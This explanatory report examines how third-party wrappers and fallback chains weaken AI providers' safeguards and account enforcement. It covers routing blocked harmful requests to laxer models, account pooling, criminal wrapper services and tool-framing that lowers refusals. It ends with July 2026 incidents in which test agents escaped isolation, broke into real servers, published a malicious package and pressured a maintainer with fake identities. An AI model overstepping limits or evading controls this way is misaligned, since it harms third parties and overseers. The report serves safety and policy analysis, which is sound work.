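The effect on protection follows from simple probability. Let $B_i$ be the event that model $i$ in a chain refuses a harmful request or its provider blocks it. The requester gets no answer only if this happens at every model, so for a chain of $k$ models

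$$P(B_1 \cap B_2 \cap \dots \cap B_k) \le \min_i P(B_i)$$

When a blocked request passes to a fallback model, the chain is never stricter than its most permissive model. If the first model's safeguards stop 95 percent of harmful requests and the second's stop 60 percent, the chain stops at most 60 percent, or 57 percent if the two fail independently. The share of harmful requests that get an answer rises from 5 percent with the first model alone to at least 40 percent.

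This inequality also applies to Anthropic's approved chains. However, Anthropic gives looser safeguards to models that can do less damage, while a developer choosing a backup from another company will usually want one that is as capable as possible. An attacker gains little if the last model in the chain is a small one that anyone can run at home, but if it is nearly as capable as the first model and has weaker safeguards, the chain removes most of the first provider's protection.

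An attacker could also copy the refused request into another service by hand, so the wrapper mainly adds speed and continuity. These matter in agent work because the wrapper can give a second model everything the stronger model has already produced, have it complete only the blocked step, and then return to the first. The reseller platform that Anthropic banned switched providers automatically after a refusal, which is a case of displacement. The documentation shows that ordinary gateways can do the same, but not how many wrappers use fallback chains or how often a harmful request succeeds on the second model.

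### How often a long run meets a block

Developers have an innocent reason to set up fallback, which is that even a low flag rate adds up over a long run. If each call has probability $p$ of a block and the calls are independent, the probability of at least one block in $n$ calls is

$$P(\text{at least one block}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Anthropic measured a block rate of 0.05 percent per call on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic. At that rate, a 20-call task would have a 1.0 percent chance of at least one block. The chance would be 9.5 percent for 200 calls and 39 percent for 1,000.

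Blocks on real calls are not independent, partly because they depend heavily on the subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collected results from outside testers of Fable 5 in June 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on about 8 percent of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks, the share was about 35 percent. Another company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. Each call in a run also repeats most of the previous call's text, so whatever triggered the first block is likely to trigger another.

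Clustering means that fewer runs are blocked, but those runs are blocked many times. Suppose that 1 percent of runs concern security and have a 5 percent chance of a block on each call, while the rest are never blocked. The average is still 0.05 percent per call. Over 200 calls, nearly every security run would be interrupted, but only about 1 percent of all runs would be, instead of the 9.5 percent expected if every call had the same independent chance of a block. For runs of equal length, differences in risk between runs can only lower the overall share interrupted, so 9.5 percent is the highest that share could be in this example.

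When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported a rate per session instead of per call. The safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, and more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback. If each call triggers the safeguards independently, a 5 percent chance per session corresponds to about 103 calls at 0.05 percent each, or 20 calls at about 0.26 percent each. These conversions are rough, because Anthropic doesn't define a session or separate short chats from agent runs. The 5 percent figure also describes the classifiers at launch, and Anthropic has since both tightened and loosened them.

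### How false alarms push users to other models

Some of Fable 5's early false alarms came from very simple questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a firsthand example in which "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8, although the same question soon worked normally.

False alarms can also affect safety work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a test in which agents judged whether biology tasks were safe to accept, without carrying them out. With GPT-5.5 in a wrapper called PI, 60 percent of the routine tasks ended in a refusal. The provider's filter blocked 40 percent of all tasks before the model could respond, and the model refused another 20 percent. An organisation that wanted to use this agent to screen biology requests would need a different model or special access.

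Approved fallback makes mistaken blocks much less disruptive. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured 93.18 percent accuracy for Fable 5 when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.56 percent when blocked questions counted as failures. Users of a wrapper without any fallback would get something closer to the second result, which gives its developers a strong reason to add one.

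A fallback rule added for harmless requests also applies to harmful ones. Suppose a wrapper sends a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and the classifier blocks 500, including 95 of the harmful ones. The other 405, or 81 percent of the blocks, are false alarms. A developer who reads the logs would reasonably conclude that most blocks are mistakes and send all 500 requests to another company's model. The 405 harmless requests would get another chance at an answer, but so would the 95 harmful ones, even if neither the developer nor the gateway's operator intended any harm.

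Providers can reduce this pressure by giving verified professionals looser safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders had faced high refusal rates across frontier models, and that OpenAI responded by giving vetted users a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

More precise classifiers help everyone else. In Anthropic's own testing, its August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect around 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with the previous safeguards. Fable 5.1 still redirects penetration testing, exploit generation and the search for vulnerabilities in compiled programs to Opus models, so people who do that work without verified access have a reason to add another company's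 model to the fallback chain.

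## What the provider can see of the people behind a wrapper

Besides blocking individual requests, providers act on what a customer does over days or weeks. They send warnings, suspend accounts and give verified professionals looser safeguards. To do this, they need to know who is making each request, but a wrapper that serves many people through one API key hides that unless its maker passes the information on.

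### How one key merges many users

An OpenClaw user with their own API key has a separate account history, but a company that hosts an assistant for thousands of people may send all their requests under one key. The provider then has a single history that mixes everyone's requests.

Suppose 10,000 users each send 100 requests a week through a company's key, and a classifier wrongly flags 0.05 percent of those requests. That produces about 500 false flags a week. If one user tries to develop malware and triggers 20 correct flags, the total rises to about 520. The weekly number of false flags would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{500} \approx 22$, so the extra 20 would not stand out.

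If the provider could count flags for each user, the malware developer's 20 flags would stand out, because an honest user would average 0.05 a week. A rule that picked out anyone with three or more flags would catch the developer, but in about one week in five it would also catch one of the honest users. That estimate assumes that false flags fall at random. In practice they cluster by subject, so an honest security engineer might get three in an afternoon, and a reviewer would have to read the requests.

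A monitor that groups requests by meaning, like the one Brown and colleagues built, might connect some of the 20 flagged requests even if the provider can't tell who sent them.

### Safety identifiers

OpenAI distinguishes a wrapper's users by the safety identifier, a code for the end user that the wrapper's maker attaches to each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to create the code by hashing the user's name or email address. Each person then always has the same code, so OpenAI can follow their requests over time without receiving the name or address. When OpenAI reports a violation, the wrapper's maker can use the code to find the customer responsible.

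OpenAI recommends identifiers for products with individual users but does not require them, and it relies on the wrapper's maker to assign them properly. If a blocked user can sign up again with another email address, the new account gets a new identifier and a clean history. In *Safety checks*, OpenAI therefore asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The best-practice guide suggests requiring a login and, for more assurance, a credit card or identity card. For visitors who have not logged in, a developer can send a session ID, which presumably does little to identify someone who comes back the next day.

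Identifiers also don't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces. An application that produces both text and images has to send the same identifier through each one, or one person will look like two people to OpenAI.

Enforcement can sometimes reach a single customer of a wrapper without a published mechanism of this kind. In January 2026, staff at the AI developer xAI reportedly lost access to Claude in Cursor, a third-party coding tool. VentureBeat cites a memo in which xAI co-founder Tony Wu passed on Cursor's explanation that Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against its major competitors. The reporting doesn't explain how Anthropic or Cursor identified xAI's staff, but it suggests that a wrapper's maker and a provider can act together against particular users.

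### Who loses access

OpenAI penalises the whole organisation for repeated high-risk requests in biology and chemistry, and usually cuts off its access after seven days. If the organisation sends an identifier for each user, OpenAI can block one person instead. After what OpenAI calls a high-confidence violation, every later GPT-5 request with that person's identifier returns an error. OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block lasts as long as the person keeps the same one.

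The difference is just as large for cybersecurity. When a customer's suspicious traffic passes OpenAI's thresholds and the customer has sent no identifiers for its end users, OpenAI may suspend the entire organisation's access to the models concerned. If each end user has a unique identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the affected user, after human review and warnings. Suspensions last seven days, but a customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore access sooner.

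In the example above, a provider without identifiers would have to either cut off 10,000 people or let one of them continue. It might hesitate longer than it would with a single user, though OpenAI has published nothing on how often it faces this choice or how it decides. Because the whole organisation could be cut off, the wrapper's maker also has a strong reason to police its own users. Neither effect changes how the classifier labels any one request. A shared key mainly weakens the provider's follow-up, which matters most when each request looks harmless and only the history is suspicious.

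Under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI keeps none of a customer's data, so reviewers have less to examine afterwards. This is probably why OpenAI also blocks these customers' suspicious cyber requests individually. It can still restrict a particular identifier or the whole organisation if the suspicious activity continues. A wrapper whose maker has chosen Zero Data Retention may therefore face stricter screening on each call than one whose data OpenAI keeps.

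An account's history can also change how closely a provider checks its next request. In June 2026, OpenAI said that a high volume of potentially risky cyber or biology requests could trigger additional checks on all of an account's requests to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, whatever their subject. For people signed in with an OpenAI account, activity in Codex could affect requests in ChatGPT, and vice versa. The checks were temporary, but new risky activity could extend them. When several people share an account, a rule like this can make screening stricter for innocent users because of other people's requests.

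### Looser screening for people the provider has vetted

A provider that knows who is asking can also relax its safeguards. OpenAI does this for security professionals through Trusted Access for Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), approved defenders "receive lower classifier-based refusals" for work such as malware analysis and testing patches. The safeguards still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

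OpenAI also loosened the model's own refusals. It trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of vetted partners, mainly to be more permissive on security tasks. The company did not intend this first preview to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5 or expect it to do better on every cyber test.

The programme now goes by the name Daybreak and has two tiers. Blue covers defensive work, such as reviewing code and responding to incidents. Red adds penetration testing and exploit development, requires stronger verification, and is open only to approved businesses, with a few exceptions. What each tier changes depends on the model, as OpenAI sets out:

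| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

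Blue approval changes nothing on OpenAI's newest general models, so someone who wants looser screening there has to pass the stricter vetting.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction between Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Because of their status, those given access might get answers to requests that Fable's classifiers block.

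OpenAI grants approval to a named person, organisation or project, not to software. An approved team can call the API from its own tools, but the tools must request the looser setting. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, a request that leaves out the relevant parameter gets standard safeguards, even from an approved project. Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's interfaces for generating text, doesn't support the looser setting for Terra. A third-party wrapper that uses that interface, or doesn't send the parameter, would keep a vetted professional under stricter screening than OpenAI has approved.

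Conversely, if an approved company built Daybreak into a product for its customers, all of them would get the looser safeguards, although OpenAI had vetted only the company. The wrapper itself would then be lowering the safeguards. OpenAI forbids approved customers to resell, proxy or embed their access, or to extend it to external users in any other way. A company that also serves customers through the API must limit Daybreak to its internal projects. OpenAI runs a separate partner programme for external-facing uses.

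These prohibitions are mostly terms of use, which a company could break, but some technical limits support them. Projects approved for GPT-6 Cyber must list the internet addresses from which they will send requests, which makes it harder to pass their access key to someone else. Individuals who apply for Blue must protect their account with a physical security key, so that a thief with only the password can't use their approval. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet this requirement.

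### The dispute over Claude subscriptions

From January to June 2026, Anthropic and its users argued about how people paid to use Claude through third-party wrappers, not about vetting. Many people had been running these wrappers on flat-rate Claude subscriptions instead of paying the API's per-token price.

In January, Anthropic blocked outside tools that presented themselves to its servers as Claude Code to use a subscription. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the main reason was technical instability, because unauthorised wrappers introduced bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic could not properly diagnose. According to VentureBeat, users often blame the model when such a wrapper fails. Anthropic's abuse filters also banned some users by mistake during the change, and the company said it was reversing those bans.

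Developers suspected that cost was the real reason. One estimated that a month of heavy Claude Code use could consume more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices, while the Max subscription cost $200. An agent that runs all night uses far more computing power than a person typing questions.

In April, Anthropic stopped letting people use Claude subscriptions to run OpenClaw and similar tools. Anthropic's Boris Cherny said in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", and that Anthropic managed its capacity carefully and was giving priority to customers who used its own products and API. People could still run Claude in these wrappers if they paid through the API or bought extra usage.

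In May, the company partly reversed itself, announcing that subscribers could use outside agents again but would pay for them from a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*. Many subscribers objected, and on 15 June Anthropic paused the plan. For now, third-party apps still draw on ordinary subscription limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* still describes subscription login as designed for ordinary use of Claude Code and its other native applications, so the long-term position of outside wrappers remains unsettled.

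None of the reasons Anthropic's staff gave involved misuse or missed detections. The API also stayed open to third-party wrappers throughout the dispute, with its classifiers running, so the dispute isn't evidence that these wrappers weaken screening.

### Criminal services built on closed models

Some wrappers exist to sell access to a closed model to people who want to misuse it. The provider sees the account the seller uses, which may be stolen, and has no direct information about the buyers.

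Microsoft took one such network, which it tracks as Storm-2139, to court. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group used customers' exposed credentials to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The group altered what the services would do and resold access to them. Some members built the tools, others adapted and sold them, often at several price levels, and the buyers used them to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

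In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, which let it seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and it was preparing referrals to law enforcement in several countries. Microsoft gives no total for images or customers. An anonymous tip to its lawyers alleged that one proxy had over 3,500 users, but some of the people who wrote to the lawyers were suspected members of the operation trying to blame each other.

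Stolen credentials undermine account enforcement because the account's history belongs to an honest customer. Suspending the account stops the thief but also cuts off the customer. In the Microsoft case, criminals used a wrapper to get harmful images from a closed service, which Microsoft says took deliberate efforts to bypass its safeguards. The case is weak evidence about classifiers for weapons or malware, which screen for other things.

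Other sellers advertise what appears to be their own model. The original WormGPT was a hacking tool that appeared on criminal forums in 2023, and its name has become a label for similar products. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* describes a June 2025 report on two of them by the security company Cato Networks. Cato's researcher Vitaly Simonovich gained access to both, and they produced phishing emails and password-stealing malware on request. He then got them to reveal parts of their system prompts, which pointed to xAI's Grok in one case and Mistral's Mixtral in the other.

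Only the Grok product, which Simonovich described as "a wrapper on top of Grok", used a closed model. Anyone can download Mixtral and run it without a provider, so no company could have screened that traffic. The Grok product clearly got past the model's refusals, but the findings don't establish whether xAI had a separate classifier on those requests, so they can't show that a wrapper weakened one. Prices for such tools ran from about €550 for a year to €5,000 for a private installation. Neither xAI nor Mistral had answered CyberScoop's questions by publication, and the article reports no action against the sellers.

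A more recent product, Xanthorox, followed the same pattern. Its sellers advertised it as a private, self-hosted AI that could write malware and ransomware. The February issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that it actually ran on several commercial models, including Gemini, joined with open-source agent software. Google disabled all the accounts and developer projects it had linked to the service. Google did not publish how many customers or requests the service had, or how many of those requests Google's safeguards blocked.

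Google's investigators add that criminals have struggled to develop their own models and rely on established ones. This gives the provider some power, because a service built on Gemini loses access to it when Google closes the service's accounts. The seller can try to return with new accounts or a different provider's model, and stolen API keys help with both. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports a thriving black market in such keys, which attackers often take from vulnerable open-source AI tools.

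Gateways attract attackers because they connect an application to many providers. In March 2026, a criminal group inserted credential-stealing code into several software projects, including LiteLLM. The May issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) warns that this could expose many customers' keys because many developers use LiteLLM.

### Resellers with thousands of accounts

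A company that hosts an assistant sends many people's requests through one account. Large resellers also spread their traffic over many accounts, so an account no longer corresponds to one person or even one customer.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI developers, which collected Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. They reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access to it and to other companies' models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

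The totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many ordinary developers would exceed. But the averages for individual campaigns varied widely. Moonshot, one of the three developers, had over 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts, or at least 3,400 per account. The later campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged about 43,000. A limit on exchanges per account would therefore have caught some of these campaigns much more easily than others.

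Anthropic found the connections in other data. Accounts linked to DeepSeek, the second developer, shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Request metadata and internet addresses helped link accounts to each developer, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic detected the third campaign, by MiniMax, while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

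A provider can thus learn a good deal about who is behind a wrapper from billing records, timing and network data, even without a safety identifier. But the organisations identified this way had sent millions of requests over a sustained period. A single buyer who sends 50 requests through a reseller leaves much less evidence, and those requests may be spread across several accounts that also handle other people's requests.

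Software for pooling accounts is also publicly available. Google's May report describes a China-linked group that used it to combine accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that such tools could hide individual users' traffic from safety monitoring, and suggests that providers look for signs of account pooling in network data. The software also has legitimate uses, such as managing a company's own keys in one place, so its presence alone doesn't show that anyone behind it is misusing a model.

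Anthropic has responded with classifiers that detect distillation and tools that detect coordinated accounts. It has also tightened verification for the education, research and start-up programmes that fraudulent customers exploited most.

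## How the model's own behaviour changes inside a wrapper

Providers rely on the model's own training as well as on classifiers and account reviews. The text a wrapper sends can weaken or strengthen the effect of that training.

If a model refuses harmful requests more or less often inside a wrapper, the number of harmful answers that get past the provider changes, even if the classifiers are as accurate as before. Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of harmful requests in a chat but only 70 percent in a wrapper, and a classifier misses 5 percent of the harmful answers in both settings. The share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer reaching the user rises from 1.0 percent (0.20 × 0.05) to 1.5 percent (0.30 × 0.05), a 50 percent increase.

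### Why refusal training may not carry over

Developers do much of their refusal training on conversations in which a person asks for something harmful and the model learns to decline in words. An agent's harmful step may instead be a command in the middle of a long job, and the job may contain no message like the ones in training. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training from human feedback failed to prevent misaligned behaviour once a model moved from chat to agentic tasks.

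Developers also train agents to finish tasks despite errors and dead ends, and a model trained this way may treat a restriction as another obstacle. The input is also less familiar, and the model may have to infer from scattered files and tool results that a step is harmful, whereas a chat request often makes its purpose clear.

The wrapper may also replace the system prompt that the provider wrote for its own product. OpenAI's system prompt for Codex encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. A third-party wrapper that calls the same model through the API supplies its own prompt, and OpenClaw's generally pushes the model to act. Instructions in a shared prompt can also interfere with each other. When Gringras tested a wrapper that he later left out of his main experiment, a restrictive test prompt stopped GPT-5.2 from using the wrapper's functions in all ten cases.

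AgentHarm, a 2024 set of malicious tasks for agents with tools, showed that leading models were surprisingly compliant with openly harmful requests. A study of browser agents from the same year found that, when controlling a web browser, models often attempted harmful requests that they refused in a chat. The problem has persisted since newer models replaced the ones in both studies. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that three models refused harmful requests less often when the requests took the form of tool use. Across 1,040 matched pairs of requests, refusals fell by 10.9 to 40.2 percentage points.

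### The same questions through three wrappers

Developers train models in other behaviours besides refusal. Gringras, a physician at Harvard, tested several of these by giving six models the same questions directly and through three simple wrappers. He used the February 2026 versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The figures here come from the October 2026 version of the paper.

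The questions came from four sources:

- **BBQ** has multiple-choice questions that test for social stereotypes. In many of them the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the unbiased choice is "unknown". Gringras used 800.
- **TruthfulQA** has 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions.
- **A sycophancy test** has questions in which the user expresses an opinion and the model should not simply agree. Gringras used 500.
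- **XSTest and OR-Bench** together supplied 500 requests. The model should refuse 125 of them and answer the other 375, many of which merely sound dangerous.

The first wrapper, ReAct, lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools for up to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, and the model used a tool in about a quarter of the runs. The second wrapper adds a critic, a copy of the model that checks the first answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The model may then revise its answer once. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call and combines the results.

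The experiment put 2,617 questions to each of six models in each of four set-ups, which produced 62,808 responses. Gringras excluded 2,696 of them, mostly because an older Gemini model had been used by mistake for the sycophancy questions. That left 60,112 responses, each scored as safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of safe responses without a wrapper and the change in percentage points with each wrapper.

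| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy test) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| All six | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

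Map-reduce clearly lowered the overall score, with about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Gringras wanted to show that the other two wrappers had a negligible effect, which requires more than failing to find a difference.

### How equivalence testing works

A study may find no significant difference because it is too small. Suppose 76 of 100 answers are safe without a wrapper and 75 of 100 with one. The 90 percent confidence interval for the change runs from about −11 to +9 percentage points, so the wrapper could be making the model considerably less safe or more safe.

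Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest change that would still count as negligible. If $\delta$ is the true change, two one-sided tests then try to reject two hypotheses:

$$H_1: \delta \le -\Delta \qquad\qquad H_2: \delta \ge +\Delta$$

If the researcher can reject both hypotheses, the true change probably lies within the margin. In practice, they can check whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies within the margin.

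Gringras set the margin at 2 points. The interval was −1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 for the critic, so both wrappers passed. Both wrappers probably lowered the score, because neither interval includes zero, but by too little to matter under the chosen margin. For map-reduce, even the 95 percent interval, from −8.1 to −6.4, was far outside the margin.

A margin of 2 points makes sense for scores around 76 percent, but it would be too wide for rare and severe harms. If a model refused 99.5 percent of requests for help with a weapon, a drop of just under 2 points would make it comply almost five times as often, and the two set-ups could still count as equivalent in a large enough study.

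Pooling can also hide changes that cancel out. The critic raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points but lowered accuracy from 84.9 to 67.9 percent on BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer. When Gringras tested each wrapper on each source of questions separately, only 4 of the 12 comparisons met the 2-point standard. On XSTest and OR-Bench, the only source with requests the model should refuse, the critic met the standard and ReAct did not. ReAct's effect there is therefore uncertain, and the result doesn't establish that it made refusals worse.

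The wording inside a wrapper can matter more than its structure. In a follow-up with 300 BBQ questions, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only how forcefully the wrapper told the model to check for bias. Accuracy was lower with the most aggressive wording than with a neutral one in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2. The models more often replied that the answer could not be determined, even when the passage contained it. A developer who adds such an instruction to make an agent fairer could therefore make it less accurate.

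### The wrapper that lost the answer options

Three of the four sources use multiple-choice questions. In map-reduce, the call that split up the question received the answer options but rarely copied them into the sub-questions, so the model usually answered each sub-question as if it were open-ended. Only the final call, which received the original question again, had to turn those answers into a choice.

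Gringras traced this by recording the text of each call in 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the original inputs but in only 8 of the 423 calls that answered sub-questions. He then built a version that gave the options back, and ran it on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions with five of the models. The share of the loss that this recovered is

$$R = \frac{\text{safe with options restored} - \text{safe under map-reduce}}{\text{safe when asked directly} - \text{safe under map-reduce}}$$

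Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers directly, 157 under map-reduce and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. Restoring the options therefore recovered 29 of the 32 safe answers lost, so $R$ is 91 percent. $R$ was 66 percent for DeepSeek, 63 for Mistral, 40 for GPT-5.2 and 0 for Llama 4. The restored prompt also told the model to consider the options, so that instruction may explain some of the gain.

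A separate experiment on 220 questions measured how much question format matters without a wrapper splitting anything up. On sycophancy, five models gave safe answers 33.7 percent of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3 percent in open-ended form. With the same change in format, BBQ scores rose from 94.3 to 99.2 percent, while scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 85.4 to 76.2 percent. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring.

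*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier account of the same research, concluded that the map-reduce effect was a format effect. The October version more cautiously treats lost options as a plausible cause of part of the decline, and it revises the BBQ format gap from 16.2 points to 4.8. Anyone who ran these tests through such a wrapper would still see the 7.3-point drop, but the drop doesn't measure how much less safe the model became.

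On sycophancy, even the direction of the map-reduce effect depended on the model. On the same questions, Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points from 49.0 percent, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points from 11.0 percent, so both ended near 30 percent. The average over all the models barely moved, so a developer who relied on it would badly misjudge either model.

Another reason for caution is that Gringras built plain versions of the wrappers for the experiment, without web access or the long system prompts of a product like OpenClaw. He also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. With Opus's results excluded, the map-reduce drop shrinks to 5.6 points but remains highly significant.

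### Why refusals can fall while other scores hold steady

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* found that refusals fell by up to 40 points, while two wrappers in Gringras's study changed almost nothing. These results don't necessarily conflict. The first study varied the form of harmful requests and counted refusals, whereas Gringras kept the question the same, varied the software around it, and mostly measured bias, truthfulness and sycophancy.

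Only 125 of his 2,617 questions, or about 5 percent, were requests a model should refuse. If a wrapper had reduced refusals of those requests by 20 points and changed nothing else, the pooled score would have fallen by about 1 point, which is within the margin, so his pooled result is compatible with a large drop in refusals. It is evidence that a simple wrapper need not change a model's answers to ordinary questions.

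The method of counting refusals can also create false differences. Gringras compared his main method, in which a language model judged each response, with a common shortcut that searches for typical refusal phrases. The shortcut would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings, partly because it wrongly counted an agent's wordy reasoning as partial compliance.

Both studies score only the model's replies, so neither tests a provider's classifiers. Lasso's comparison of two wrappers, by contrast, did count how often a filter blocked something. Neither study measures catastrophic misuse either. Gringras limited his experiment to relatively well-understood properties, and argues that if scores on these properties are fragile, it is an open question whether current tests can measure catastrophic risks from agents.

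### Whether answers predict actions

Even inside a wrapper, Gringras's models only answered questions and took no actions with consequences. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call such tests "questionnaire-style assessments" and argue that they can't establish how safe an agent is. In these tests, the model reads a short description of a situation and judges it or picks an action, and the researcher treats the answer as a sign of how the model would behave.

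That inference needs two assumptions. The model's answers must carry over to its behaviour inside a wrapper, and its behaviour in the situations described must carry over to other real situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the wrapper assumption, which they consider strong and unsupported. For it to hold, behaviour would have to stay the same despite differences in four respects:

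- **Inputs.** An agent often has to infer what a questionnaire states outright.
- **Outputs.** A questionnaire may offer two or three actions. An agent can do anything its tools allow, including things the test's designer never thought of.
- **Interaction.** An agent's actions affect what it encounters next, while a questionnaire usually ends after one reply.
- **Internal processing.** The model may process a hypothetical question differently from a task that it is carrying out.

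Questionnaires also rely on the model to accurately predict and report what it would do. A model could be wrong about itself, just as a person who sincerely expects to stay calm in an emergency may panic. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young extend the argument to training, where values that developers shape with short, chat-like examples may hold for short chats but not for agents.

These differences make the assumption doubtful but don't refute it. A questionnaire can be useful even if its scores don't match an agent's behaviour exactly, as long as models with better scores also behave better. Psychologists apply the same standard to personality tests, expecting people who score high on extraversion to act in more extraverted ways. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and accept that the question is empirical.

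Gringras's table can be used to check, in part, whether scores at least rank models consistently. Among the five models that took every test, Opus 4.6 came first in all four set-ups. GPT-5.2 was second when asked directly but fourth with the critic, and Llama 4 rose from last to second under map-reduce. Many of these gaps are too small to mean much, but DeepSeek's fall from 3 points ahead of Llama 4 to almost 13 points behind is harder to dismiss. Rankings can therefore change with the wrapper even when the questions stay the same, and before accounting for any difference between what models say and what they do.

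### The July 2026 incidents

Evidence about actions comes from three organisations, which each discovered in July 2026 that agents in their cybersecurity tests had attacked real systems.

Agents at OpenAI were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can develop working attacks on software flaws. They escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find solutions to the test. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

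The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incidents it found. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and a later search found a fourth, from January.

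The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found its incident while the test was still running. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

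All three turned off safeguards on purpose, because they wanted to measure what the models could do at full strength, but they didn't turn off the same ones:

| Organisation | Safeguards off or reduced | Safeguards still in place | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Production classifiers, production system prompts and automatic review of risky actions; cyber refusals reduced | Isolated test environment with network controls | Blocked, but the agents got around the controls |
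| Anthropic | Production classifiers and misuse monitoring | The models' normal safety training | Open by mistake, though the prompt said there was none |
| AISI | The developers' cyber classifiers | Isolation from the institute's other systems, and general security monitoring | Open on purpose |

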